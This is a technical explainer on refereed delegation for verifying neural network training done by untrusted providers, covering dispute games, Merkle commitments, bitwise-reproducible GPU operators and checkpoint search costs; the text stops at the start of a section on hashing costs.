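# Refereed delegation of neural network training with reproducible operators

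## Background: checking training done by someone else

In refereed delegation of neural network training, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers it does not trust and still gets the result that honest training would have given. If the providers return different results, a referee with very little computing power traces the disagreement to one small operation and recomputes only that operation. The method comes from cryptography. Gensyn, a company that builds systems for machine learning among parties with no reason to trust one another, adapted it to training in 2025.

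The client needs such a method because a finished network is a file of numbers that doesn't reveal how long the provider trained it or on which data. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of cheat. A lazy provider stops early and returns an approximate result, while a malicious one tampers with the training data or plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The client might catch a lazy provider by testing the network, but a malicious one is much harder to catch. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor. The network can then behave normally on every test the client thinks to run.

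A provider could instead attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program. Heuristic methods need less computation. In proof-of-learning, for example, the provider saves intermediate versions of the network, and a verifier reruns the parts of training where the weights changed most. Researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning, and according to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, such methods also miss small manipulations of the data. Some chips can attest to the code they ran, but most GPUs (the parallel processors used for nearly all training) lack this feature.

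### Refereed delegation

A client can pay several providers to do the same job and compare their results. Taking a majority vote works only if most of the providers are honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that a client can learn the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest, while doing hardly any of the computation itself.

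A program's run is a sequence of states, where a state is everything the program has in memory at that moment, and each step turns one state into the next. If two providers start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a step that both entered with the same state and left with different states. Only one outcome of that step can be correct, so at least one provider got it wrong, and the referee can find out which by running that step alone.

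The referee uses binary search to find the first step where the two providers disagree. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes this search as used in Quin, the prototype that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built for ordinary Windows programs. Suppose the run has *n* steps. The referee asks both providers to commit to their state after *n*/2 steps. If the two states match, it next asks about step 3*n*/4; if they differ, it asks about step *n*/4. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so a run of a million steps needs about twenty questions. The journal version of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's work, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the protocol for any efficiently computable function.

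In the neural network setting, a provider who runs the job and claims a result is called a trainer, and the exchange of questions and answers is called a dispute game. The referee can be the client or a smart contract, which is a program that the computers of a blockchain run jointly and whose outcome they all accept.

Arun and colleagues state the guarantee for any number of trainers. If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts that trainer's output and shows that every different output is wrong. The client need not know which trainer is honest, and all the others may collude to deceive it. An output is correct if it is what the agreed program produces from the agreed data. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, note that the known protocols suit fully specified deterministic computations whose inputs the referee can read in full; they do not assess whether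 the program was a good one to run.

If no trainer is honest, the client ends up with a wrong result. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and trainer A cheats at step 100 and trainer B at step 700. Their states first differ at step 100, so the referee reruns that step and rules against A. It has no reason to check step 700, so it accepts B's output, which is also wrong. When *k* dishonest trainers claim *k* different outputs, the referee exposes *k* − 1 of them and accepts the last. If they all claim the same wrong output, there is no dispute and the referee reruns nothing.

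### Training states and hashes

To apply this to a neural network, we have to define its states and steps. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them, and training changes them a little at a time. In each step, the trainer runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass), measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to that error (the backward pass), and updates the weights using a rule called the optimizer.

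Most optimizers store values from one step to the next. Adam, a very common one, stores two running averages for every weight, which together take up twice as much space as the weights. Two trainers with identical weights but different stored values would get different weights at the next update. The training state therefore has to include both the weights and the optimizer's stored values. A checkpoint is the training state saved after a given step.

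A single training step is a large computation made up of operators. Each operator performs one operation on a block of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization. The computational graph records the order in which the operators run and which operators use each one's output.

A billion weights in 32-bit numbers fill 4 gigabytes, and the values Adam stores for them fill another 8. That is too much to send to the referee at every question, so trainers send hashes instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore serves as a commitment, because the trainer can reveal the data later but cannot swap in other data.

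A Merkle tree extends the commitment to many items at once. Take four items A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The trainer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair that remains:

- P = H(H(A), H(B))
- Q = H(H(C), H(D))
- root = H(P, Q)

The trainer sends the referee only the root. To prove later that C is the third item, the trainer reveals C, H(D) and P. The referee hashes C, combines H(C) with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root. A false C would lead to a different root. The proof here contains two hashes. For a million items it would contain about twenty, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. In Quin the items are pieces of the program's memory, so a referee can check one step without receiving the rest of the memory.

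### Why honest trainers can disagree

All of this assumes that a step has exactly one correct outcome, which is not true of neural network arithmetic as trainers ordinarily run it.

Computers store most of the numbers in a network in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 (2 to the power 24) the format can hold only every second whole number. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls midway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the usual rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. Hence:

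- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Both answers obey IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is not associative, so the way a sum is grouped can change the result.

Neural networks compute many long sums, including every entry of a matrix product. A GPU may split such a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor adds the terms in order. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another source of differences in NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, circuits built for fast matrix multiplication, which use their own internal formats and ways of accumulating a sum. In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one matrix operation with the same inputs on a single processor, using four popular software libraries and a plain loop, and got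 five different hashes. When they used only PyTorch and varied the hardware, every result was again different, even when the only change was how many cores of the same processor model the program could use.

Setting the software to a "deterministic mode" does not solve this. Donaghy and colleagues separate two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, and most machine learning frameworks offer a mode for that. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as two GPU models. A deterministic computation is not necessarily bitwise reproducible. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, no routine in cuDNN, the company's neural network library, guarantees identical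 bits across architectures.

In a dispute game, two honest trainers with different GPUs would send different hashes. The search would then lead the referee to a step that both had carried out faithfully, and the referee would rule against whichever trainer's hardware rounded differently from its own.

A checker can't accept results that only nearly match, because small differences grow during training. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error in the last digit of one weight slightly changes the network's outputs, then the corrections computed in the backward pass, and then every weight at the next update. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with all randomness fixed, but in the second run they changed a single weight by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows.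 The accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three (41.27% versus 30.85%). Both networks ended near 90% accuracy, but with very different weights.

Rounding in the libraries has the same effect. Summers and Dinneen varied only cuDNN's nondeterminism, which in one test changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Pairs of trained networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs with different random starting weights. Similarly, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training led to 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for different random seeds.

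It is less clear how long a network stays this sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained networks to a chosen point, copied them, slightly changed one copy and trained both onward under identical conditions. Changing one weight early on reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the effect shrank rapidly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, and the distance between copies did not grow exponentially. Summers and Dinneen saw a slower decline. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes, the finished networks varied nearly as much as before. A short fine-tuning job on a pre-trained network may therefore drift little, but it would still fail a hash comparison, because a single differing bit changes the hash. A tolerance wide enough to accept the drift of an honest run from scratch could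 easily also accept a dishonest run with a few poisoned examples.

### Dispute games before Verde

Blockchain developers took up the idea first, because having every computer in the network repeat a long calculation is extremely expensive. Systems such as TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism let a few parties do the calculation elsewhere and use a smart contract as referee. To ensure that each step had one correct outcome, the earlier systems ran programs on restricted virtual machines without floating-point numbers or parallel threads, both of which neural networks depend on. Zheng and colleagues estimated that running a network this way took on average 620 times as long as running it normally.

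Zheng and colleagues' own system, Agatha, played the dispute game on the computational graph instead of a virtual machine. The parties first find the operator on which they disagree, then the single addition or multiplication inside it, and the contract carries out only that operation. The search has two stages because one network contained up to 30 billion basic operations, and a record of all of them would have taken more than 600 gigabytes. To keep honest parties in agreement, Zheng and colleagues required either strict IEEE 754 arithmetic or integers, and fixed the order of every floating-point sum. (Gensyn later described Agatha as using fixed-point numbers, which is narrower than the paper's description.) On three well-known image classifiers, Agatha took an average of 3.0% longer than the original computation.

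Agatha covered inference, the use of a finished network. Zheng and colleagues compared results across CPUs, not GPUs, and left training as future work. Training repeats the graph over many steps, adds a backward pass and an update to each, and carries gigabytes of state from one step to the next. Verde, which Arun and colleagues published in February 2025, handles this by searching first for the disputed training step and then for the disputed operator within it. It relies on RepOps, a library of operators that add numbers in the same order on every supported machine.

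## Writing operators that give the same bits on every machine

RepOps builds on RepDL, an open-source library that Microsoft put online in 2023. Arun and colleagues know of no open-source library before it that made operators reproducible by controlling the order of floating-point operations. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) sets out the library's two rules. A basic operation, such as a square root or an exponential, must return the correctly rounded result (the exact answer rounded once). Any larger operation must combine basic operations in one fixed order. RepDL supports only 32-bit numbers and part of the PyTorch framework. Gensyn adopted the approach, wrote the operators needed to run and train language models such as DistilBERT and the Llama family, and later added 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

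### Adding in a fixed order

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a network's computing time. Each entry of the product C = AB is a sum: multiply the entries of one row of A by those of one column of B, then add up the products. RepOps uses three nested loops:

```
for each row i of A:              # in parallel
    for each column j of B:       # in parallel
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:     # always in this order
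            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

No entry of C depends on any other, so the GPU can compute them in any order or all at once. Order matters only in the innermost loop, which computes a sum. If the products are 0.5, 1,000,000,000 and −1,000,000,000, the loop adds them in that order and gives 0 on every machine. Adding the last two first would give the exact answer, 0.5, but a dispute game only requires that the machines agree.

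The GPU can still divide C into blocks of whatever size suits its memory. According to Gensyn's *Internals*, a page of the current RepOps documentation, the kernels (programs that run on a GPU) adapt these blocks to each GPU but always divide the inner dimension, indexed by k, the same way.

This loop is slow for small matrices because they have too few independent sums to keep every GPU core busy. Xie and colleagues reason that adding in sequence is efficient as long as there are more sums than cores. One layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 needs 802,816 sums per image, enough to occupy all 6,912 cores of an NVIDIA A100. The product of two 64-by-64 matrices has only 4,096 entries, so with one entry per core, about two fifths of the A100's cores would be idle.

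In practice, even larger matrices can leave threads idle, because a fast kernel usually has each thread compute a block of entries to reuse the numbers it has loaded. With blocks of 8 by 8, the product of two 256-by-256 matrices occupies only 1,024 threads. An ordinary library can split each sum among idle threads, but the sequential loop prevents this. In line with this, Arun and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown at size 256 than above 1,024.

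### Fixed orders that run in parallel

Additions can follow a fixed order even when some of them run in parallel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a sum as a dependence tree. The leaves are the numbers to add, and each junction is an addition that can run only once its two inputs are ready. Swapping those inputs never changes the result, but regrouping the additions can. Two kernels return the same bits if they round every addition the same way and their trees match except for such swaps.

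Adding *n* numbers takes *n* − 1 additions whatever the shape of the tree, but the shape determines how many of them have to wait for one another. Here are two trees for eight numbers:

- Sequential: ((((((a + b) + c) + d) + e) + f) + g) + h
- Balanced: ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

To add eight numbers, the sequential tree takes seven rounds of one addition each. The balanced tree takes three, because the GPU can do four additions at once, then two, then one. For 1,024 numbers, the sequential tree takes 1,023 rounds and the balanced tree takes 10. Each tree fully determines the bits of its result, though the two results may differ. RepDL offers both orders under separate names to avoid confusion.

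GPU compilers do not normally add numbers in one fixed tree. Yang and colleagues worked on Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Its autotuner compiles many versions of a kernel, which spread the data over the threads in different ways, and keeps the fastest. Suppose four threads each hold two of the eight numbers. Triton normally has each thread add its own pair and then combines distant threads first, which gives (a + b) + (e + f) and (c + d) + (g + h). With eight threads holding one number each, it starts with a + e, b + f, c + g and d + h. The autotuner's choice of layout therefore changes the tree, which may change the bits of the result.

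Yang and colleagues added a mode that always combines neighbours first, so both layouts produce the balanced tree. Since the layout no longer affects the result, the compiler can pick a faster one. They used this to move each sum into a single warp, a group of 32 threads that can exchange values directly instead of through slower shared memory.

With both changes, 19 of 27 kernels across NVIDIA's GB300 and H100 came within 10% of the speed of their free-order versions. On the H100, six of ten matched or beat the free-order version, while the slowest on the GB300 ran at 57% of the free-order speed. Each comparison took place on one GPU, so these figures measure only how fixing the order affects speed. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether different machines produce the same bits, so the results do not show that GPUs from different vendors agree.

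A matrix multiplication kernel can gain parallelism in a similar way by splitting the inner dimension into parts. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, split one sum of 576 products on a GB300 into three parts of 192, added each part separately and merged the three totals. This is reproducible if every machine splits at the same points and merges in the same order. cuBLAS does not guarantee this, because where it splits the sum depends on the GPU and the shape of the matrices.

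### When a fixed order is not enough

All of this assumes every machine rounds an addition the same way. Arun and colleagues rely on the hardware following IEEE 754, which NVIDIA GPUs generally do for 32-bit numbers but less widely for 16-bit ones. The matrix circuits in recent GPUs are a particular problem because one instruction adds a group of products, and vendors round the intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at low precision, adding in a fixed order does not make different vendors' GPUs produce the same bits. It makes the sums exact instead, so neither the order nor the intermediate rounding affects the result.

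Their format, MXFP4, stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale, which is a power of two. All the products in one sum are then whole multiples of some small unit. Call these multiples p₁ to p_K. If

|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p_K| < 2²⁴,

then every partial sum, in any order, fits into the 24 significant digits of a 32-bit floating-point number, and no addition rounds. In training on web text, 99.2% of the matrix entries needed no more than 24 digits. CertiSum checks a cheap upper bound on the sum and recomputes an entry exactly if the check fails. For attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, and for most weight-gradient products, it uses exact kernels from the start.

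Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200 and got the same bits throughout. With the vendors' own matrix libraries, the losses (training errors) on the two machines differed from the first step onward, by up to 13% on web text and 20% on code. At the larger input sizes, matching the bits made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% longer.

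RepOps also uses exact sums in some places. In Open-1B, the language model that Donaghy and colleagues trained with it, most matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers and add the products in 32-bit integers. Integer addition is associative unless it overflows, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Part of the backward pass through attention adds its terms as 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a fixed scale.

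### Products, quotients and very small numbers

Even when the order of additions is fixed, a processor can compute each step in several ways. For example, every iteration of the matrix multiplication loop computes *a* × *b* + *c*. A processor can round the product and then round the sum, or it can use a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once at the end. In arithmetic with three significant decimal digits, if *a* = *b* = 1.01 and *c* = −1.02, the exact product is 1.0201. Separate instructions round it to 1.02 and return 0, while the fused instruction returns 0.0001.

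Compilers fuse operations when it looks advantageous, and their choices vary with the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues write that RepOps forbids fusion everywhere, by switching it off when compiling for CPUs and using explicitly separate instructions on GPUs. RepDL leaves fusion on because it is faster and more precise. According to the current RepOps documentation, however, the RepOps kernels also accumulate with fused instructions, which contradicts Donaghy and colleagues' account. Either convention works if every party follows it, but two honest trainers whose copies of the library used different conventions would end up in a dispute. The client therefore has to specify the exact version as part of the job.

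Division can differ between machines as well. Microsoft's *RepDL* code page lists dividing by 10, square roots and matrix multiplication among the PyTorch operations whose results vary between devices even in deterministic mode. One cause, Donaghy and colleagues explain, is that an ordinary processor divides a block of numbers by a whole number directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. Rounded to three digits, 6 ÷ 7 is 0.857, but 1 ÷ 7 is 0.143, and 6 × 0.143 is 0.858. Training averages gradients at every step, so this difference would show up immediately. For these averages, Donaghy and colleagues compute the reciprocal once and multiply by it on every machine.

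Machines also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 10⁻³⁸. Below it are the subnormal numbers, which keep fewer digits as they approach zero and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. If a program halves 2⁻¹²⁶ and then multiplies the result by 2¹²⁷, a machine that keeps subnormals gets 1, and one that replaces them with zero gets 0. RepOps makes every machine replace subnormal inputs and results with zero, because Apple's GPUs cannot keep them.

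### Functions and formulas

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that IEEE 754 does not require functions such as exp and tanh to be correctly rounded, so the mathematical libraries of two platforms can return different results. Libraries approximate these functions, and a small error can change the rounded result. For example, e^0.999 is 2.71556…, which rounds to 2.72 at three digits, but an approximation that is too low by 0.001 gives 2.71456, which rounds to 2.71. Xie and colleagues give the logarithm as a real example, since its precision differs between the GNU and Intel libraries.

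There are two ways to remove the difference. One is to write the approximation as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications and run the same sequence everywhere. The result may be slightly off, but it is the same on every machine. Arun and colleagues described the first RepOps versions of exp, sin, cos and tanh as working this way. The other is correct rounding, in which the library computes enough extra digits to determine which way the exact value rounds. This takes more computation, but the answer no longer depends on the method, so two people can write the function independently and still get the same result. RepDL uses correct rounding, and Gensyn now states that RepOps does too for exp, sin and tanh. For the error function, which is used in the common activation function GELU, RepOps uses fixed-point arithmetic with extra digits.

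Formulas need the same care, because two algebraically equal expressions can round differently. Batch normalization subtracts a mean *m* from a value *x*, divides by a spread *s*, multiplies by a weight *w* and adds an offset *b*. A library may compute this as ((*x* − *m*) / *s*) × *w* + *b* or as (*w* / *s*) × (*x* − *m*) + *b*. With *x* − *m* = 1, *s* = *w* = 3 and *b* = 0, three-digit arithmetic gives 0.999 for the first and 1 for the second. RepDL treats each version as a separate operator with its own name, and Xie and colleagues switch off the compiler options that would rearrange a formula.

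### Random numbers

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, among other things. A generator produces them from a starting number called the seed, but the same seed can give different numbers on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each come with a different generator.

Even a single NVIDIA GPU can give different results, because thousands of lanes draw random numbers in parallel. For example, if two lanes fill eight weights with random values, four each, the third weight gets the third number from lane 1. If four lanes fill two each, it gets the first number from lane 2.

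The cause is that an ordinary generator carries an internal state, which changes with every draw, so each number depends on what the lane drew before. A counter-based generator has no such state. It computes the value at position *i* directly:

value(*i*) = *f*(seed, *i*)

Open-1B sets its initial weights with Philox, a random number generator that computes each value by scrambling its position with integer operations, which are exact on all hardware. Any lane on any machine can therefore compute the value for weight 5,000,000 without producing the ones before it, and the number of lanes doesn't affect the result. The 2025 version of RepOps still relied on the generators built into PyTorch and CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

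Each use of randomness also needs its own range of positions, so that two uses don't draw the same numbers. Converting uniform random integers into normally distributed weights usually involves functions such as the logarithm, which must then be reproducible too.

Stochastic rounding requires far more of the random number generator. Low-precision training often loses small updates. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1.00 gives 1.00 again, no matter how many times the optimizer repeats it. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so it would round 1.001 up to 1.01 one time in ten.

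With stochastic rounding, a model with a billion weights may need a billion random draws in every step, and one differing draw can change a weight and therefore the hash. With a counter-based generator, the seed, the step and the weight's index determine each draw, so a referee can repeat the rounding of any single weight. Donaghy and colleagues decided against stochastic rounding for Open-1B because it would have meant building the generator into the optimizer. They dealt with an instability in the 8-bit arithmetic by recomputing the scale from the weights at every step, which requires no randomness. Gensyn's documentation lists stochastic rounding kernels among the additions in versions 0.7 and 0.8 of its inference software.

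### Testing an operator

To test an operator, an implementer runs it on two machines with the same inputs and compares the output bytes. An ordinary equality check can miss differences because it treats 0 and −0 as equal, although their bits differ. Developers more often accept any result within a tolerance of a reference, but Rhyner and colleagues warn that many incorrect kernels can pass this test.

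The test can miss a difference in the order of addition if its inputs are poorly chosen. If every input is a small whole number, no addition rounds, so every order gives the same sum. Yang and colleagues found that inputs of similar size can also hide a change in how the additions are grouped. In one set of tests they therefore drew every input set twice, once in the ordinary way and once with magnitudes spread over the whole range of the format. To check that the test would catch a different order, they also ran it on a kernel they had deliberately broken so that it merged its partial sums in reverse. The matrix shapes need to vary too, since a library may switch methods from one shape to the next. Yang and colleagues compared their own kernels with cuBLAS on 110,813 random shapes, using ten sets of inputs for each.

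Special inputs can reveal the order of addition directly. Yang and colleagues set all the products in a sum to zero except a tiny number *r* at the start and a large pair, +*L* and −*L*, later in the sum. If +*L* is added to a running total that already includes *r*, rounding removes *r* and the final result is 0. If the pair lies wholly in a later part that is summed separately, it cancels there and *r* remains. As they moved the pair along the sum of 576 products, the result stayed at 0 until the pair reached position 192, where the second part begins. *Hawkeye* uses similar inputs to find the rounding direction, the treatment of subnormals and the order of addition in NVIDIA's Tensor Cores.

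After testing single operators, the implementer can test a whole training run. Microsoft publishes the hashes that a small digit-recognition network should have before and after training with RepDL, so anyone can check a new device against them. If the final hash doesn't match, the implementer knows that something went wrong but not where. Rhyner and colleagues also recorded a fingerprint of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that pass between operators) at every step, which narrows down where the error began.

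Passing such tests does not prove that two kernels agree on all inputs. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that reads the compiled code of two kernels, reconstructs their dependence trees and certifies the kernels as equivalent only if the trees match. They ran it on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels on the GB300, and every pair it certified returned identical bytes in testing. The program fails to certify some kernels that do agree. It also checks only the assembly code, which must still be translated into the instructions that the GPU executes. The GPU's driver sometimes does this translation when a kernel loads, so a driver update can change the output bits of an unchanged kernel. An implementer should repeat the tests after every driver update.

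Equality tests also miss any fault that is the same on every machine. In an early run of Open-1B, the 8-bit attention kernel returned zero for all the query gradients, which tell the optimizer how to adjust one part of the attention mechanism. Every machine would have returned the same zeros, so a comparison between machines would have passed. Donaghy and colleagues traced the fault only after the gradients had begun to rise slowly, about 116 billion tokens (word pieces) into training.

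Yang and colleagues found a similar fault in cuBLAS. For certain matrix shapes with an inner dimension of 8,648, the library splits the work among nine groups of threads, which together cover only 8,640 products, and never adds the last eight. This happens on both the GB200 and the GB300 under version 13.1 of the library, so their results can match and still be wrong. With random inputs, the missing terms amount to about 3% of the typical size of an entry, which a loose tolerance would accept. Yang and colleagues exposed the fault by filling both matrices with ones. Every entry of the product should then have been 8,648, but it came out as 8,640.

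## Committing to the run and finding the first disputed step

Two honest trainers who start from the same state reach the same state after every step if their operators return the same bits on every machine and they run exactly the same program on the same data. The client therefore has to describe the job completely before training starts.

### What the parties agree on beforehand

Arun and colleagues have the client supply the network's graph, its initial weights, the training data and settings such as the optimizer and the batch size. The graph lists every operator after the ones whose outputs it uses, so that both trainers number the operators the same way. In practice a complete description contains:

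- the computational graph, with its operators in order
- the initial weights, or the seed and generator that produce them
- the training data and the order in which the run uses it
- the seed for any other random draws
- the number of steps and the batch schedule, including how each batch splits into smaller groups (the trainer adds up one gradient per group, so the grouping affects the rounding)
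- the optimizer and its settings, including the learning rate at every step
- the exact version of the operator library
- the spacing of the checkpoints

Programs in general don't run for a fixed number of steps. In Quin, as van den Hooff and colleagues describe it, two providers can claim runs of different lengths, and the client searches only as far as the end of the shorter one.

The description should also include decisions that engineers usually make during a run, such as whether to leave out a batch that produces an unusually large gradient. If two honest trainers relied on their own judgement, they could end up with different weights. In Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues replaced this judgement with a rule that skips five optimizer updates when the overall size of the gradient exceeds 5. The rule took effect twice during the run.

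The order of the data is easy to get wrong because, with an ordinary data loader, changing the number of GPUs changes which examples go into which batch. Donaghy and colleagues compute the order from the seed and the lists of data files, so it does not depend on the machines. They use SHA-256 to turn the name of each data source into a number, because Python's built-in hash function can return a different number for the same name each time the program starts.

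### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Write C₀ for the initial training state and C₁ to Cₙ for the states after each of the *n* steps. If two trainers start from C₀ and claim different final states, Verde's first phase finds the first step where they diverged. During training, each trainer saves N checkpoints at regular intervals, the last of which is the final state. The exchange then runs as follows:

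1. Each trainer sends the referee the hash of its final state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. Each trainer sends the hashes of all N checkpoints, in order.
3. The referee compares the two lists and announces the first position where they differ. The trainers still agreed at the checkpoint before it, so they diverged in the interval between the two.
4. Both trainers load the last matching checkpoint and rerun that interval, this time saving checkpoints closer together.
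5. They send the new hashes, and the referee again looks for the first mismatch. This repeats until the checkpoints are one step apart.

At the end, the referee has a single training step, the hash both trainers accept for the state before it, and their two different hashes for the state after it.

A dishonest trainer gains nothing by sending false hashes, even though the referee sees no actual states during this phase. Each new list has to start with the last hash that both trainers accepted and end with the hash that the trainer already gave for the end of the interval. The two lists therefore start the same and end differently, and false hashes in between can only move the first mismatch. The hash before the mismatch is correct because the honest trainer sent the same one, so the dishonest trainer has to defend a false result computed from a correct starting state. The same is true of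 a trainer that never ran the job and invented every hash.

For a run of 80,957 steps, the binary search in *Refereed delegation of computation* would need up to 17 rounds. Arun and colleagues chose lists because a trainer has fewer than a hundred checkpoint hashes to send at a time, and sending them all at once is more efficient than asking about them one by one. Twenty hashes total 640 bytes, while a binary search among them would take four or five rounds. *TAO* (2025), a later dispute protocol for neural networks that tolerates small rounding differences, also divides the disputed range into N parts, but it searches operators rather than training steps.

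The version of Verde that Gensyn describes as deployed uses binary search. Each trainer commits to every training step, combines these commitments in one Merkle tree, and reveals parts of the tree as the search proceeds. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses a similar tree, whose leaves are hashes of the weights at regular intervals. An auditor repeats the training, and the two parties descend from the root to find the first matching leaf that is followed by a mismatch. A single root commits the trainer to its whole history before any dispute begins, but the trainer must compute all of those hashes during the original run, even if nobody challenges the result.

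### How much training the trainers repeat

With lists and sparse checkpoints, the trainers do the extra work only when there is a dispute. The first rerun covers one of N intervals, or 1/N of the training. The next covers 1/N of that interval, or 1/N² of the training, and so on. Call the total share S:

S = 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

Multiplying both sides by N gives NS = 1 + S, so

S = 1/(N − 1).

This is about 5.3% for N = 20 and 1.0% for N = 100. With N = 2, the trainers would save only the midpoint and end of each interval, as in a plain binary search, and S would be 1, so they would repeat about as many steps as the whole run contains.

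As an example, take a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Open-1B, with N = 20. Suppose one trainer cheats at step 30,000.

| Round | Steps between checkpoints | Last matching state | First differing state | Steps to rerun for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,048 | 28,336 | 32,384 | 4,048 |
| 2 | 203 | 29,960 | 30,163 | 203 |
| 3 | 11 | 29,993 | 30,004 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 29,999 | 30,000 | none |

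Each trainer reruns 4,262 steps, or 5.3% of the job, and sends about 70 hashes, totaling just over two kilobytes. So far, the referee has only compared these hashes.

When more than two trainers claim different results, Arun and colleagues suggest playing the two-party game repeatedly, either against one opponent after another or as a knockout tournament. An honest trainer may have to rerun a different part of the job each time, because its opponents may have cheated at different steps. With eight trainers, the honest trainer would repeat up to about 16% of the training in a three-round tournament, and could repeat 37% if it played its seven opponents in turn.

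### Storing the checkpoints

A trainer can rerun an interval only if it has kept the full training state from the start of that interval. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights. Each weight takes 2 bytes, and Adam stores two running averages per weight at 4 bytes each, so a checkpoint takes 10 bytes per weight, or 16.1 gigabytes in total.

Arun and colleagues estimate the storage for Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100. These figures cover only the weights, stored as 32-bit numbers. Including Adam's stored values triples the storage.

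| Checkpoints | Share of training rerun | Open-1B, full state | Llama-8B, weights only | Llama-8B, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.32 TB | 0.64 TB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.6 TB | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Storing 100 checkpoints instead of 20 saves about 4% of the training time in a dispute but takes five times the disk space in every run. If disputes are rare, 20 is probably the better choice. During a dispute, the trainer also needs disk space for the more closely spaced checkpoints. It can delete these once the referee has picked an interval, but it should keep the original ones until every opponent has conceded or lost.

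Fixed-order operators do avoid the need to store large rounding records. Srivastava and colleagues keep different GPUs in agreement by having the trainer compute in higher precision and record which way it rounded intermediate results, so that the auditor can round the same way. For GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, the compressed records take 18 to 20 megabytes per step. Over 80,957 steps they would take roughly 1.5 terabytes, for a model less than a tenth the size of Open-1B. The Merkle tree takes only kilobytes in their experiments.

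### What a checkpoint commitment covers

A plain hash of the training state is enough for the search, but Verde's commitment also covers the individual operators in the step, including those of the backward pass and the update. For each operator, the trainer hashes a short record that includes the hashes of the input and output tensors. The record hashes are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and its root is the commitment for the checkpoint. Because the new weights and optimizer values are outputs of the update operators, the root also commits the trainer to the new training state.

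This format stops a trainer from changing its account between the two phases. Suppose the commitments were plain hashes of the state, and trainer B tampered with one update at step 30,000. After the first phase, the referee would ask both trainers for a hash of each operator's output in that step. B could then run the step honestly and send hashes that match trainer A's, so the referee would find no operator to check. To show that B's new hashes don't lead to the state B committed to, the referee would need to receive and hash gigabytes of data.

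With Verde's format, the referee rebuilds the Merkle root from the list of operator hashes and compares it with the root B sent for step 30,000 in the first phase. If B submits the honest list, the rebuilt root matches A's root instead of B's, and B fails the check. The only list that passes is the one B committed to, which includes the tampered operator.

In Open-1B, the hash for each step covers the data batches, the weights, the optimizer's values and the gradients, but not the other results that pass between operators. This is enough to identify a disputed step. To search inside that step, the trainers would have to rerun it and commit to every operator.

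### The cost of hashing

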